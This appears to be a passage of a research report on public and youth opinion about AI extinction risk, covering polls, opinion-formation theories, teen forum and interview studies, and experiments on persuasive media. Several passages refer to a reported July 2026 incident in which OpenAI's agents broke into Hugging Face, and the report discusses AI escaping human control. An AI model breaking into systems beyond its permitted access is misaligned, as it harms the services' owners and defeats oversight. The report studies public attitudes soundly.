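The 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025), and the 2026 figures from YouGov (2026). Two other polls had similar totals of 43%, one in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and one in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

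The age gap in concern has closed, but there is no good evidence that it has reversed. In March 2025, under-30s were eight points less concerned than over-65s, but each group had fewer than 300 people, and the margin of error for the difference is over ten points after allowing for YouGov's weighting. The one-point difference in 2026 is even less meaningful. Chance can't easily explain the fall from a 30-point gap in 2023 to none, though. Even if each age group had only 200 people in 2023, the margin of error for that change would be about 17 points.

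The questionnaire used in the second 2023 poll may have widened the gap between young and old people that year, but it probably didn't create it. In that poll, people answered the extinction question in the middle of a series about the end of humanity. In 2025 and 2026, they answered it after a long series of other questions about AI, including how concerned they were about deepfakes, job losses and weapons. This difference could explain the whole change between the polls only if it affected young and old people very differently. The much larger first poll of 2023 also had a strong age effect, according to YouGov, even though it had no series of questions about extinction.

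In 2026, 22% of under-30s also answered "not sure", compared with 15% of people aged 65 and over. Among those who gave an opinion, 55% of the younger group and 52% of the older group were concerned, so the earlier gap between the age groups doesn't reappear when unsure respondents are excluded.

Young adults and older people ended up about equally concerned. Concern among older people rose in each of the three polls. Among young adults, it fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, then rose by 16 points in a year, a larger rise than chance would easily produce.

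Young adults' answers about extinction may partly reflect their mood about AI in general. In March 2025, 29% of under-30s chose "concerned" to describe how they felt about advances in AI, compared with 66% of people aged 65 and over. A year later, the figures were 39% and 53%. Pew Research Center found that young adults' fears about jobs also grew in this period.

Two other results fit this explanation. Between March 2025 and spring 2026, the share of all adults who thought AI was already more intelligent than people, or was likely to become so, fell from 60% to 54%, while the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 37% to 45%. If most people worried about extinction because they expected superintelligence, the two figures should have moved in the same direction. But the fall is barely statistically significant, and people could also expect AI to end humanity in other ways, such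 as through weapons that people direct.

### What a concerned answer means

In the second 2023 poll, young adults were more worried than older people about several possible causes of human extinction, and the age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroid impacts, alien invasions, acts of God and a worldwide inability to have children as it was for AI. The gap was larger still for extinction in general, which concerned 62% of under-30s and 29% of people aged 65 and over. The 60% for AI is therefore poor evidence that young people had noticed something about AI that older people had missed, and seems more likely to reflect a general tendency to worry about the end of the world.

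Young and old people were equally likely to be concerned about only two items on the list, nuclear weapons and world war. This helps test whether bogus respondents produced the age gap. Any young respondents who claimed to be concerned about everything on the list would have raised the figure for nuclear weapons too. Such respondents could have added several points to the figure for AI, but not 30.

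People who often used AI tools were more concerned about AI ending humanity (63%) than people who never used them (37%). Both groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), but non-users were less concerned about some of the other causes. Young and old people differed in much the same way, and young people use AI more, so the difference between users and non-users may largely be an age difference.

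As in the poll of teenagers, whether people say they are "concerned" can depend on both how likely an outcome seems and how bad it would be. The second 2023 poll asked about likelihood separately, and for some causes the results differed widely from those for concern. 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers expect such an event without dreading it.

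For AI, the two figures were close, with 44% calling it at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% concerned, though these were not necessarily the same people. The question set no deadline, so one person who answered "likely" may have been thinking of 2035 and another of the year 3000. Young adults seem to have had an earlier date in mind. 30% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, compared with 13% of people aged 65 and over. The difference was smaller for longer periods.

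Some of the answers can't be estimates of probability. 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of humanity in general, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Nuclear extinction can't be more probable than extinction from any cause. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific, easily pictured event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

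The same thing may have happened in 2026, though less clearly. In a YouGov survey from February and March, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI in particular. Since AI is only one technology, concern about it should have been no higher if people's answers were consistent, but the difference could be chance.

Milder wording gets much more agreement. In the spring 2026 poll, 80% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. That is a kind of loss of control, but respondents could be thinking of an insurance company that lets software reject claims. Pollsters studying views on extinction need to ask about probability, timing and worry separately. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 American adults how worried they were about AI's negative effects,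 how high they thought the risk of extinction was within 10 and 50 years, and which threats to humanity's existence seemed most likely.

### Comparing AI with other dangers

In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three causes most likely to bring about human extinction. Among under-30s, 21% chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over. This ten-point gap is slightly larger than chance would easily produce. AI ranked third among under-30s, about level with a pandemic (20%) but far behind nuclear war (61%) and climate change (49%). It ranked seventh among those aged 65 and over.

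This is consistent with the gap in concern having disappeared. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still pick the three most likely causes, so the question measures how likely people think AI is to cause extinction compared with other threats, not how worried they are overall. Some answers may also have been jokes, since 6% of under-30s picked a zombie apocalypse and almost nobody aged 65 and over did.

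By contrast, the Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) reports that voters aged 18 to 34 put less emphasis than voters overall on "possible AI superintelligence" when considering the greatest risks posed by AI. They also put less emphasis on cyberattacks and the displacement of blue-collar workers. Both groups worried most about misinformation and about people thinking less for themselves. Yale undergraduates run the poll, and for the spring 2026 edition the survey company Verasight questioned 3,429 registered voters from 9 to 23 March, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. The margin of error was ±2 points for the young group and ±1.4 for the full sample.

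The students' summary doesn't give the size of the difference, so its importance is hard to judge. The summary compares young voters with the full sample, which includes them, so the difference looks smaller than it would in a direct comparison with older voters. If the young were 30% of the weighted sample, for example, their gap with everyone else would be about 1.4 times their gap with the total. The poll's recent funding came from Yale's program for the study of antisemitism, which has no obvious stake in what people think about superintelligence.

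Young people can name AI more often than older people as a likely cause of extinction and still give superintelligence less weight, because the two polls offered different alternatives. YouGov's respondents compared AI with asteroids and volcanoes. Yale's respondents compared superintelligence with other harms from AI, including its effects on the environment. Young voters were far more concerned about those effects than voters overall, and ranking them higher meant ranking something else lower. The polls also used different age ranges, and the term "superintelligence" refers to a kind of system without specifying any harm.

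So the two polls can't extend the series that began in 2023. Only YouGov's question about concern has stayed similar enough to do that, and it no longer shows young people to be more worried than older people.

### Why people who expect extinction may rank AI low

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top two issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. These figures cover voters of all ages, because the full breakdowns by group are available only to paying subscribers.

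Thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity appears to have had almost no bearing on whether a voter made it a top issue. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without naming AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5% of the rest (4% of all voters, out of the other 73%). Both percentages are rough because the survey figures are rounded.

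A person can reasonably believe that AI will probably end humanity and still vote on other issues. Suppose a 26-year-old thinks this will probably happen within the next two centuries. Rent takes half of his income, he has no health insurance, and neither candidate in his district has ever mentioned AI. He would be right to name housing and healthcare as his top voting issues, because his vote could affect them. He might also think extinction is likely because no government can prevent it.

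The headline's "don't care" is too strong, because voters who could choose only two issues may have cared about others. The Yale Youth Poll was less restrictive. It repeatedly showed voters two issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Voters chose AI in only 24% of its comparisons, while the average for all issues is necessarily 50%. AI ranked just below China and the war in Ukraine, and well below the cost of living, which voters chose 84% of the time. AI was therefore probably not a close third choice for many voters.

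Some of the 27% may also not have held the belief firmly, since respondents can quickly call extinction "likely" without committing themselves to anything. The 27% were hardly more interested in AI policy than other respondents, which would be odd if many of them had thought hard about the question and concluded that their children would probably be killed.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. The magazine has some evidence for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which it describes as the two most exposed to AI so far. Jain compares this with abortion, where earlier polls did not show how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. His poll closed five weeks before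 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether such an incident is enough to change voters' priorities.

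## Where young people's views come from: theories, interviews and media

When teenagers talk about AI without much steering from a researcher, they mostly mention things they have come across themselves, such as homework, fake images and chatbots that seem oddly human. They rarely mention AI escaping human control. This only loosely fits the idea that people judge risks by the examples they can easily recall, and researchers have barely tested the other main theories of opinion formation on this subject.

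### Three accounts of how opinions form

According to the "impressionable years" hypothesis from political science, people change their attitudes easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then tend to keep them. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested this in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), using repeated surveys of the same American adults around elections between 1956 and 1980. Those aged 18 to 25 changed their political attitudes most. The tendency to change dropped soon after that age and stayed low.

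The hypothesis has held up well for party loyalty. Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach (2023) found that political events around the age of 18 had an especially strong influence on how Americans voted for decades afterwards, though their model worked best for white voters. The hypothesis does less well for single issues. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that many people's answers on particular policies changed almost at random from one interview to the next.

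AI is a single issue, so a view of it formed at 17 may not last. In *Politics Matters* (1997), David Sears and Nicholas Valentino followed adolescents and their parents through the 1980 presidential campaign. They found that the adolescents' views became firmer mainly on what the campaign was about, such as the candidates and parties. This suggests that a teenager's opinion of AI should last if AI dominated the news while the teenager was forming it.

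If the hypothesis is right, today's young adults will change their minds about AI more than older adults do, and will then keep the views they form. Nobody can check the second part before the 2030s. Polls offer little support for the first. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose between 2022 and 2023 by 13 points among under-30s, and by 16 points among both people aged 50 to 64 and those over 65. This is a weak test, however, because the overall share can stay the same even when many individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

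The second account is the availability heuristic. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described how people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the famous sex. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found the same kind of error in judgements of danger. People overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated deaths from less dramatic ones such as asthma.

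This account has also largely held up. Evan Weingarten and Wesley Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies in which people listed either a few or many examples of something before making a judgement about it. The number of examples had a medium-sized effect on people's judgements, but how easy it felt to think of them explained only a third to a half of that effect.

Availability is hard to apply to AI because it can support opposite predictions. A robot army from a film is easy to picture, which should make catastrophe seem more likely, but nobody can remember a real AI takeover, which should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) showed that imagining an event can either raise or lower people's estimates of its likelihood. They asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students given vague, hard-to-picture symptoms, such as an inflamed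 liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had imagined nothing. An AI system that quietly pursues the wrong goal is probably also hard to picture, so trying to imagine one may make the risk seem less likely.

The third account is that young people learn their opinions from parents, friends and teachers. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed 1,669 American high school seniors and many of their parents in 1965. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), they reported a correlation of 0.47 between parents and children on party loyalty, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was much lower on specific questions, and close to zero on whether people should be allowed to make speeches against religion. Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers (2009) found a similar pattern in the next generation. Children resembled their parents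 most when the parents cared about politics and gave consistent signals. Some of the resemblance is probably genetic, since twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable.

Friends and teachers seem to influence young people's views less than one might expect. Logan Strother and colleagues (2021) studied American college students whose universities had assigned them roommates, which largely avoids the problem that people choose friends who agree with them. Roommates had a modest influence on each other's political ideology. Kenneth Langton and Jennings (1968) found that high school civics courses had almost no effect on most students' political attitudes, although they had a larger effect on Black students.

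If this account is right, we would expect teenagers to share their parents' view of AI risk when the parents have a clear view and mention it often, but not when the parents never talk about it.

### Do young people think machines have minds?

People who already see machines as having minds may find it easier to imagine an AI that pursues its own aims. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) found that adults judge minds on two separate dimensions, experience (the capacity to feel things like pain and joy) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). Their respondents gave a robot some agency but almost no experience.

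Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 each spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that a hidden adult controlled. A researcher then interrupted a game and ordered the robot into a closet, while the robot objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark. Most of the children thought the robot was intelligent, had feelings and deserved fair treatment, but most did not think it should be free or have the right to vote. The 15-year-olds attributed less of a mind to it than the younger children did, though more than half still thought it had mental states.

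Age also affects whether a machine with a mind seems frightening. Kimberly Brink, Kurt Gray and Henry Wellman (2019) showed each of 240 children and teenagers aged 3 to 18 either a very humanlike robot or a machinelike one. Those over nine found the humanlike robot creepier, but younger children did not. How creepy the children found a robot was related to how much of a mind they thought it had.

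These studies used robots, but today's teenagers mostly encounter AI as text. In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025, asking whether the chatbot they often used seemed more humanlike or machinelike. In Brazil 54% said humanlike, as did 40% in the United States and 37% in France. At least two thirds in each country called their chatbot warm.

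Only 29% of the American teenagers agreed that chatbots were creepy or freaked them out, and fewer than 20% did in the other two countries. Bickham and colleagues suggest that discomfort is fading, because earlier American surveys found 35% and 44%. But the 35% came from 2024 and the 44% from a survey published in November 2025, just as theirs was starting. The figure therefore rose from 35% to 44% before falling to 29%, which looks more like a difference between surveys than a trend.

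In posts on Reddit, a discussion site, some teenagers describe chatbots as if they had minds. Zhu (2026), in *AI Is Turning Too Human*, quotes one who thought ChatGPT "got mad at me" and asked whether such systems were becoming conscious. Another was annoyed that it had replied "Same", as if it were a person. Zhu doubts that such posts always reflect a literal belief that AI can feel. Among posts about AI, the odds that a post was mainly about this theme fell by about a quarter each year from 2023 to 2026.

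It is unclear whether any of this bears on loss of control. The argument that AI could escape control depends on its ability to pursue goals, not on whether it has feelings. A chess program, for example, plays to win without feeling anything. So teenagers may have a bad reason for dismissing the risk if they decide that chatbots have no feelings, or for accepting it if they think ChatGPT lost its temper. A girl in Pew's 2025 survey wrote that "the wrong person could make AI turn against humans", a concern that attributes the hostile intention to a person and doesn't depend on whether AI has feelings.

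The 2025 survey of chatbot users could have tested the link but did not. The Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which ran the survey, asked teenagers whether they thought of the chatbot as a real person and whether it cared about their feelings, but not whether it had aims of its own. The survey's short list of worries covered personal data, harmful uses such as deepfakes and scams, jobs and the environment, but not loss of control. Google sponsored the survey, and the lead researcher has done paid consulting for Google. The lab discloses both facts, but they are a reason to treat the more flattering results with some care.

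### What young people bring up themselves

Zhu's study is the largest source on what teenagers say to each other about AI. He used keywords to find 12,324 posts that mentioned AI on the Reddit forum r/teenagers from January 2023 to July 2026. Several copies of a language model, each given different instructions, generated themes from a sample of 600 posts, and researchers reviewed the results. A language model then sorted the full set, in which 11,083 posts contained enough information to be given a main theme.

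Everyday and social use made up 37% of the posts, creativity 14% and schoolwork 12%. The other five themes were companionship, chatbots seeming human, telling real content from fake, personal control and safety, and the future of human roles. None of the eight themes is takeover or extinction, and "control" here means control over one's own photographs and data. In one post, a student complained that a teacher had put their picture into an image generator and planned to display the result.

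Fear of catastrophe would most naturally appear in the theme about the future. The most distinctive words in that theme were about jobs, humans being replaced, and AI's water use. The odds that a post was on this theme rose by 29% a year.

This is good evidence that loss of control is a rare topic on the forum, but not that it is absent. If one post in 200 had been about AI taking over, the sample of 600 would have contained about three, too few to form a theme. The sample contained no posts from 2026, so the news in July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face could not have influenced the list. The keywords targeted explicit mentions of AI, so the search might have missed a post that joked about robot overlords. Zhu also could not verify that the users were teenagers.

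AI as a whole was a minor subject on the forum. The keywords matched 0.43% of posts from 2023 to 2025 and 1.08% in the first seven months of 2026. This suggests that teenagers who told pollsters they were concerned about AI were not spending much of their time online discussing it.

*What Parents Can See* (2026) compares posts in parents' and teenagers' forums about AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner. Its categories of risk also focus on the user, and include dependence, harmful advice, constant agreement, and less time with real people.

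Focus groups and surveys that let teenagers choose among many worries find much the same. For *Convenience Drives Teen Generative AI Use* (2025), the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, held focus groups and then surveyed 1,000 users of generative AI aged 15 to 18. The respondents' top concern was the loss of critical thinking (19%), followed by the impact on future generations (15%). Teenagers who chose the second answer could have been thinking of human extinction, or equally of younger children not learning to write.

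Younger children describe more personal catastrophes. Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, ran three hour-long sessions in each of two American classrooms with 37 pupils aged 9 and 10. The children tried six chatbots for purposes such as homework, cooking and songwriting, and wrote down when human judgement would be better. They feared learning nothing, being caught and being expelled. One predicted that a child who let AI do the homework would fail every test, never get a job and "die of starvation".

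Dangol and colleagues report no fear of AI takeover, but half an hour with a cooking assistant gives a child little reason to think about it. Adults set the subject in other workshops too. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, worked with the Scottish charity Children's Parliament on *Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (2025), which included workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11. Some of the children no longer wanted to use the tools after learning about their environmental impact. A 2021 UNICEF report drew on workshops with 245 adolescents in five countries, but it predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what they would think now. The Children's Commissioner for England has concentrated on a harm that is already happening, and her office's 2025 report called for a ban on apps that create fake nude images.

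### Design fiction

Some researchers use design fiction, in which they invent a product or situation, describe it as if it already existed, and ask people how they would feel about living with it. They want to find out what people value before a technology arrives, while it can still be changed.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies*, worked with doctors to invent four health products. They then interviewed 16 Americans aged 13 to 17 for an hour each over Zoom in the summer of 2024. Each product had a present-day version and a more powerful future version:

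| Product | Present version | Future version |
|---|---|---|
| ScribeBot | Transcribes and summarises a doctor's appointment | Also films and analyses the patient's face and body |
| HealthRisk AI | Calculates the risk of an illness from patient records | Prescribes medicine without a doctor's approval |
| Wellbeing AI | Tracks health and gives advice | Reads emotions and alerts the doctor |
| MedHealthGPT | Discusses symptoms and offers support | Acts as a therapist and diagnoses mental illness |

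The teenagers liked most of the present versions and were warier of the future ones. They generally wanted a doctor to check any prescription, and this included the few who were open to letting AI write it. They usually wanted this human oversight because the AI might make a mistake, not because it might have goals of its own. Many were also uneasy that ScribeBot could record something that would get back to their parents, a worry that might not occur to an adult.

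In one of the quoted interviews, a teenager brought up superintelligence without being asked. The teenager distrusted ScribeBot because hackers could steal its data, and added that at some point AI "becomes more intelligent than we are" and that it was unclear what it could do with the information. But the teenager went from hacking to superhuman AI and back to medical records in a few sentences, and Lee and colleagues treat the remark as a worry about data security. A survey would probably have counted this person as concerned about advanced AI without showing how small a part the concern played.

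The interviews also offer rare evidence of where opinions come from. One teenager liked the idea of an app that alerts doctors early because, while volunteering at a hospital, they had met patients with sepsis who had ignored their symptoms until they were very ill. The same teenager distrusted the diagnostic chatbot because Google had once suggested alarming illnesses as the cause of a headache. In both cases, the teenager was judging by a memorable example. Participants who had used chatbots and search engines more often tended to trust the invented products less, because they had seen those tools make mistakes.

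Fourteen of the 16 were girls, and most came from two summer programmes about careers in healthcare, so the study is weak evidence about teenagers in general. The method is also limited because people respond to the future that the researcher has written. If the same teenagers had been given a story about an AI that resists being switched off, they would presumably have talked about loss of control at length. Their answers could show how they reason about it, but not whether they had ever thought about it before.

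### Films, videos, podcasts and books

Most people's first picture of dangerous AI comes from fiction. *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) are older than any of today's teenagers, but newer films also bring children stories of machines turning on humans. In the Netflix cartoon *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021), a phone assistant is replaced and takes revenge by ordering robots to round up humanity. Netflix told shareholders that about 53 million households had watched it in the first four weeks, a figure that included anyone who had watched for at least two minutes.

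Arguments about AI risk, as opposed to stories about robots, spread mostly through online video. Robert Miles has explained AI safety on YouTube since 2017, and Rational Animations turns similar arguments into cartoons. Kurzgesagt, a much larger science channel with a young following, released *A.I. – Humanity's Final Invention?* in 2024. Kurzgesagt has received grants from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the SPARC summer camp. Short clips from long podcast interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and other worried researchers also circulate online. Soares's book became a New York Times bestseller in 2025.

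None of this shows how many teenagers have come across the argument. YouTube shows view counts publicly but viewers' ages only to the channel's owner, and bestseller lists don't record buyers' ages. Surveys can show where teenagers look for information. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, 71% of American teenagers said they were very or extremely likely to use a search engine to learn about a new topic outside school, 54% a video platform and 47% a chatbot. In France, more teenagers were likely to ask a parent (61%) than a chatbot (50%). In Brazil, chatbots tied with search engines at 76%.

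Pew Research Center found that about a fifth of American teenagers use chatbots to get news, so some young people may first hear about the danger of AI from a product whose maker has a commercial interest in what it tells them. It is unclear whether this makes them more or less worried, since the heads of several AI companies signed the extinction statement.

Even an exact audience figure would not show how many people a video persuaded. Suppose a video about AI catastrophe gets a million views, a tenth of them from teenagers. If half of those teenagers watch to the end and one in twenty of these changes their mind, the video has persuaded 2,500 teenagers. These percentages are invented, but with real ones the number persuaded would also be much smaller than the number of views. Many viewers also seek out such videos because they are already worried, so their concern may not come from the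 video. Only randomised tests can show how much a video changes its viewers' minds.

Fiction could even work against the argument. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* has a vivid example, but they know it is made up, and they can easily answer "that's just science fiction" when anyone raises the subject.

### Conversation at home

In autumn 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed teenagers and asked their parents whether they ever talk with their teenager about using AI chatbots. Fifty-four percent said they do and 42% said no. Parents in households earning at least $75,000 a year were more likely to say yes than those in households earning under $30,000 (56% against 43%). Many parents did not know whether their teenager uses chatbots. While 64% of the teenagers said they do, only 51% of parents said their teenager does, and 28% were not sure.

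The question was about chatbot use, so a parent who had once said "don't let it write your essay" could truthfully answer yes. The share who have discussed whether AI could escape human control must be far smaller, though some parents may have talked about the risk without mentioning chatbots. Jennings and his colleagues found that children pick up their parents' politics mainly when parents give clear and repeated signals. Most American parents probably don't give such signals about AI risk.

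In the European survey for Common Sense Media, teenagers were more hopeful than parents about AI's long-term effect on society. This difference doesn't show whether teenagers copy their parents' views. Every teenager could be somewhat more hopeful than their own parents, and the most pessimistic parents could still have the most pessimistic children. To find out, researchers would have to compare answers within each family. Pew surveyed parents and teenagers in pairs, which would allow this comparison, but it asked the parents about their teenager's use of chatbots, not about AI's effect on society.

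Children can also influence their parents' views. Danielle Lawson and colleagues (2019) found in a randomised trial that parents became more concerned about climate change after their children had lessons on it. Teenagers often know more about AI than their parents, so lessons on AI could have a similar effect.

### Which account fits best

Availability fits the interviews and forum posts best. Teenagers mention cheating, deepfakes, faulty answers and chatbots that flatter them, all of which they can remember, and seldom mention a disaster that nobody has seen. But the problems they mention are also common, so a teenager who worries about deepfakes because a classmate made one may simply be well informed, not relying on a mental shortcut. Learning from parents seems a weak explanation for views on loss of control, because teenagers and their parents so rarely talk about it. Friends may matter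 more, but posts on r/teenagers suggest that they rarely discuss it either.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test because it was real and dramatic, yet almost no teenager experienced it directly. If availability is the main influence, concern about loss of control should have risen sharply among young people who heard the news, and should fade as they forget it. If the impressionable years matter most, people who were about 18 in 2026 should stay more worried than people who were 40 at the time. If families matter most, concern should have changed most in families where parents talked about the break-in.

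Telling these apart would require questioning the same young people repeatedly over years. No published study appears to have done this for views on AI risk. The closest is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two-wave survey, but it covered only adults, and its waves were about four months apart.

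## Experiments on what talks, texts and videos do to opinions about AI risk

Adults who read, watch or hear a warning about AI catastrophe usually rate the danger higher immediately afterwards. When researchers asked people to estimate the probability, the average rise was mostly between 4 and 11 percentage points. None of the studies tested teenagers or checked people's views again weeks later, and there is almost no evidence on whether younger adults react differently from older ones.

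### One evening at Harvard

At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares summarised his case in 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One of Kestin's counterarguments was that language models may be better able than other kinds of AI to interpret human goals because they learn from human writing.

Attendees picked one of seven ranges for the probability of existential catastrophe, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose by only one range, from 50% to 70%. Most people (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

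| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among the experts comes from two people, who each moved down about one range. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, but a change in only two people doesn't need an explanation.

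The pattern across the other groups is more reliable, and it makes sense that an argument has the most effect on people who haven't heard it before. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone shaken by the talk might have concluded that she had known little beforehand, which would produce part of this pattern.

The matched group may also overstate the effect, because another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise among everyone who came was smaller. Agreement with the extinction statement had little room to rise and went from 93% to 96%, though strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

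Self-selection, the lack of a comparison group and Soares's role as co-author weaken the result for any audience. The study provides almost no evidence about young people because it included only four undergraduates, so one of them changing their mind would shift that group's result by 25 percentage points.

### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, ran similar tests online. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in December 2022 for its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Each participant read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warning about AI. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles, and women's answers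 changed more than men's.

A follow-up in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven media items, each on 50 American adults. The average rise was smallest, at about 4 points, for a Fox News article and a Time article co-written by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten. It was largest, at 11 points, for a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Observatory suggests that reputable outlets have more influence, but a Fox News video did about as well as The Economist, and the groups were small. Assuming that individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the gap between two items would be nearly eight points, so even the seven-point gap between the largest and smallest rises could be chance.

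Neither study had a control group. People's estimates are unlikely to rise by seven points on their own within one short survey, so the article or video probably caused most of the change in their answers. It is less clear whether they changed their minds, because someone who gives a number, watches a frightening video and then sees the same question again can guess which way the researchers expect the number to go.

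The Observatory's other main measure is weaker. Researchers asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction, and counted them as more aware if they ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. In the first study, between 26% and 64% of participants counted as more aware, depending on the item. But anyone who has just watched a video about AI ending humanity will have AI in mind. The percentages also don't show whether anyone moved AI down. Wilson, who advocates more public outreach, similarly reports that 52% of people in a pilot study became moderately or much more concerned after reading a three-minute article. That figure alone doesn't show the average change.

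In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in humanlike terms changes people's views, and found little sign that it does. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned American adults to read one of five packets of articles. The fifth packet, "Doomsday", contained unedited excerpts about catastrophic risks and major harms to society.

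The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if their view of AI's effect on society had changed as if it had not. For confidence in safety testing, the ratio was about 37. The result for loss of human control, the measure closest to existential risk, was inconclusive.

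Hou and colleagues avoided repetition by asking different questions before and after the reading about both loss of control and safety testing. This makes it hard to tell whether people's views changed or the answers differed because the questions did. The result on AI's effect on society is therefore the most reliable of the three, but it still compares the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, not with the people who read neutral packets.

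### Randomised comparisons

The largest experiments tested a common objection to talking about extinction, that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none.

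The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one person in four moved up one point and the rest did not move. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested. The original question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so a higher rating could mean that people thought a catastrophe was more likely or only that they thought AI was more capable of causing one. To address this, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately about likelihood and impact in the later experiments.

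The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who saw the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely to be a general effect. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

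This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make adults care less about bias or misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it doesn't settle whether governments and funders get distracted from those problems. Survey respondents can rate both kinds of risk highly, but funders have to divide limited grant money between them. Schools likewise have to divide limited class time between topics such as extinction and deepfakes.

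Tone may matter as well as subject. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment she ran with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles that explained how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

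The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found this article less credible than the others, which partly offset its effect. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them.

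Johanna warns that she tested too many things without strong hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on long-term risks, helped pay for the study.

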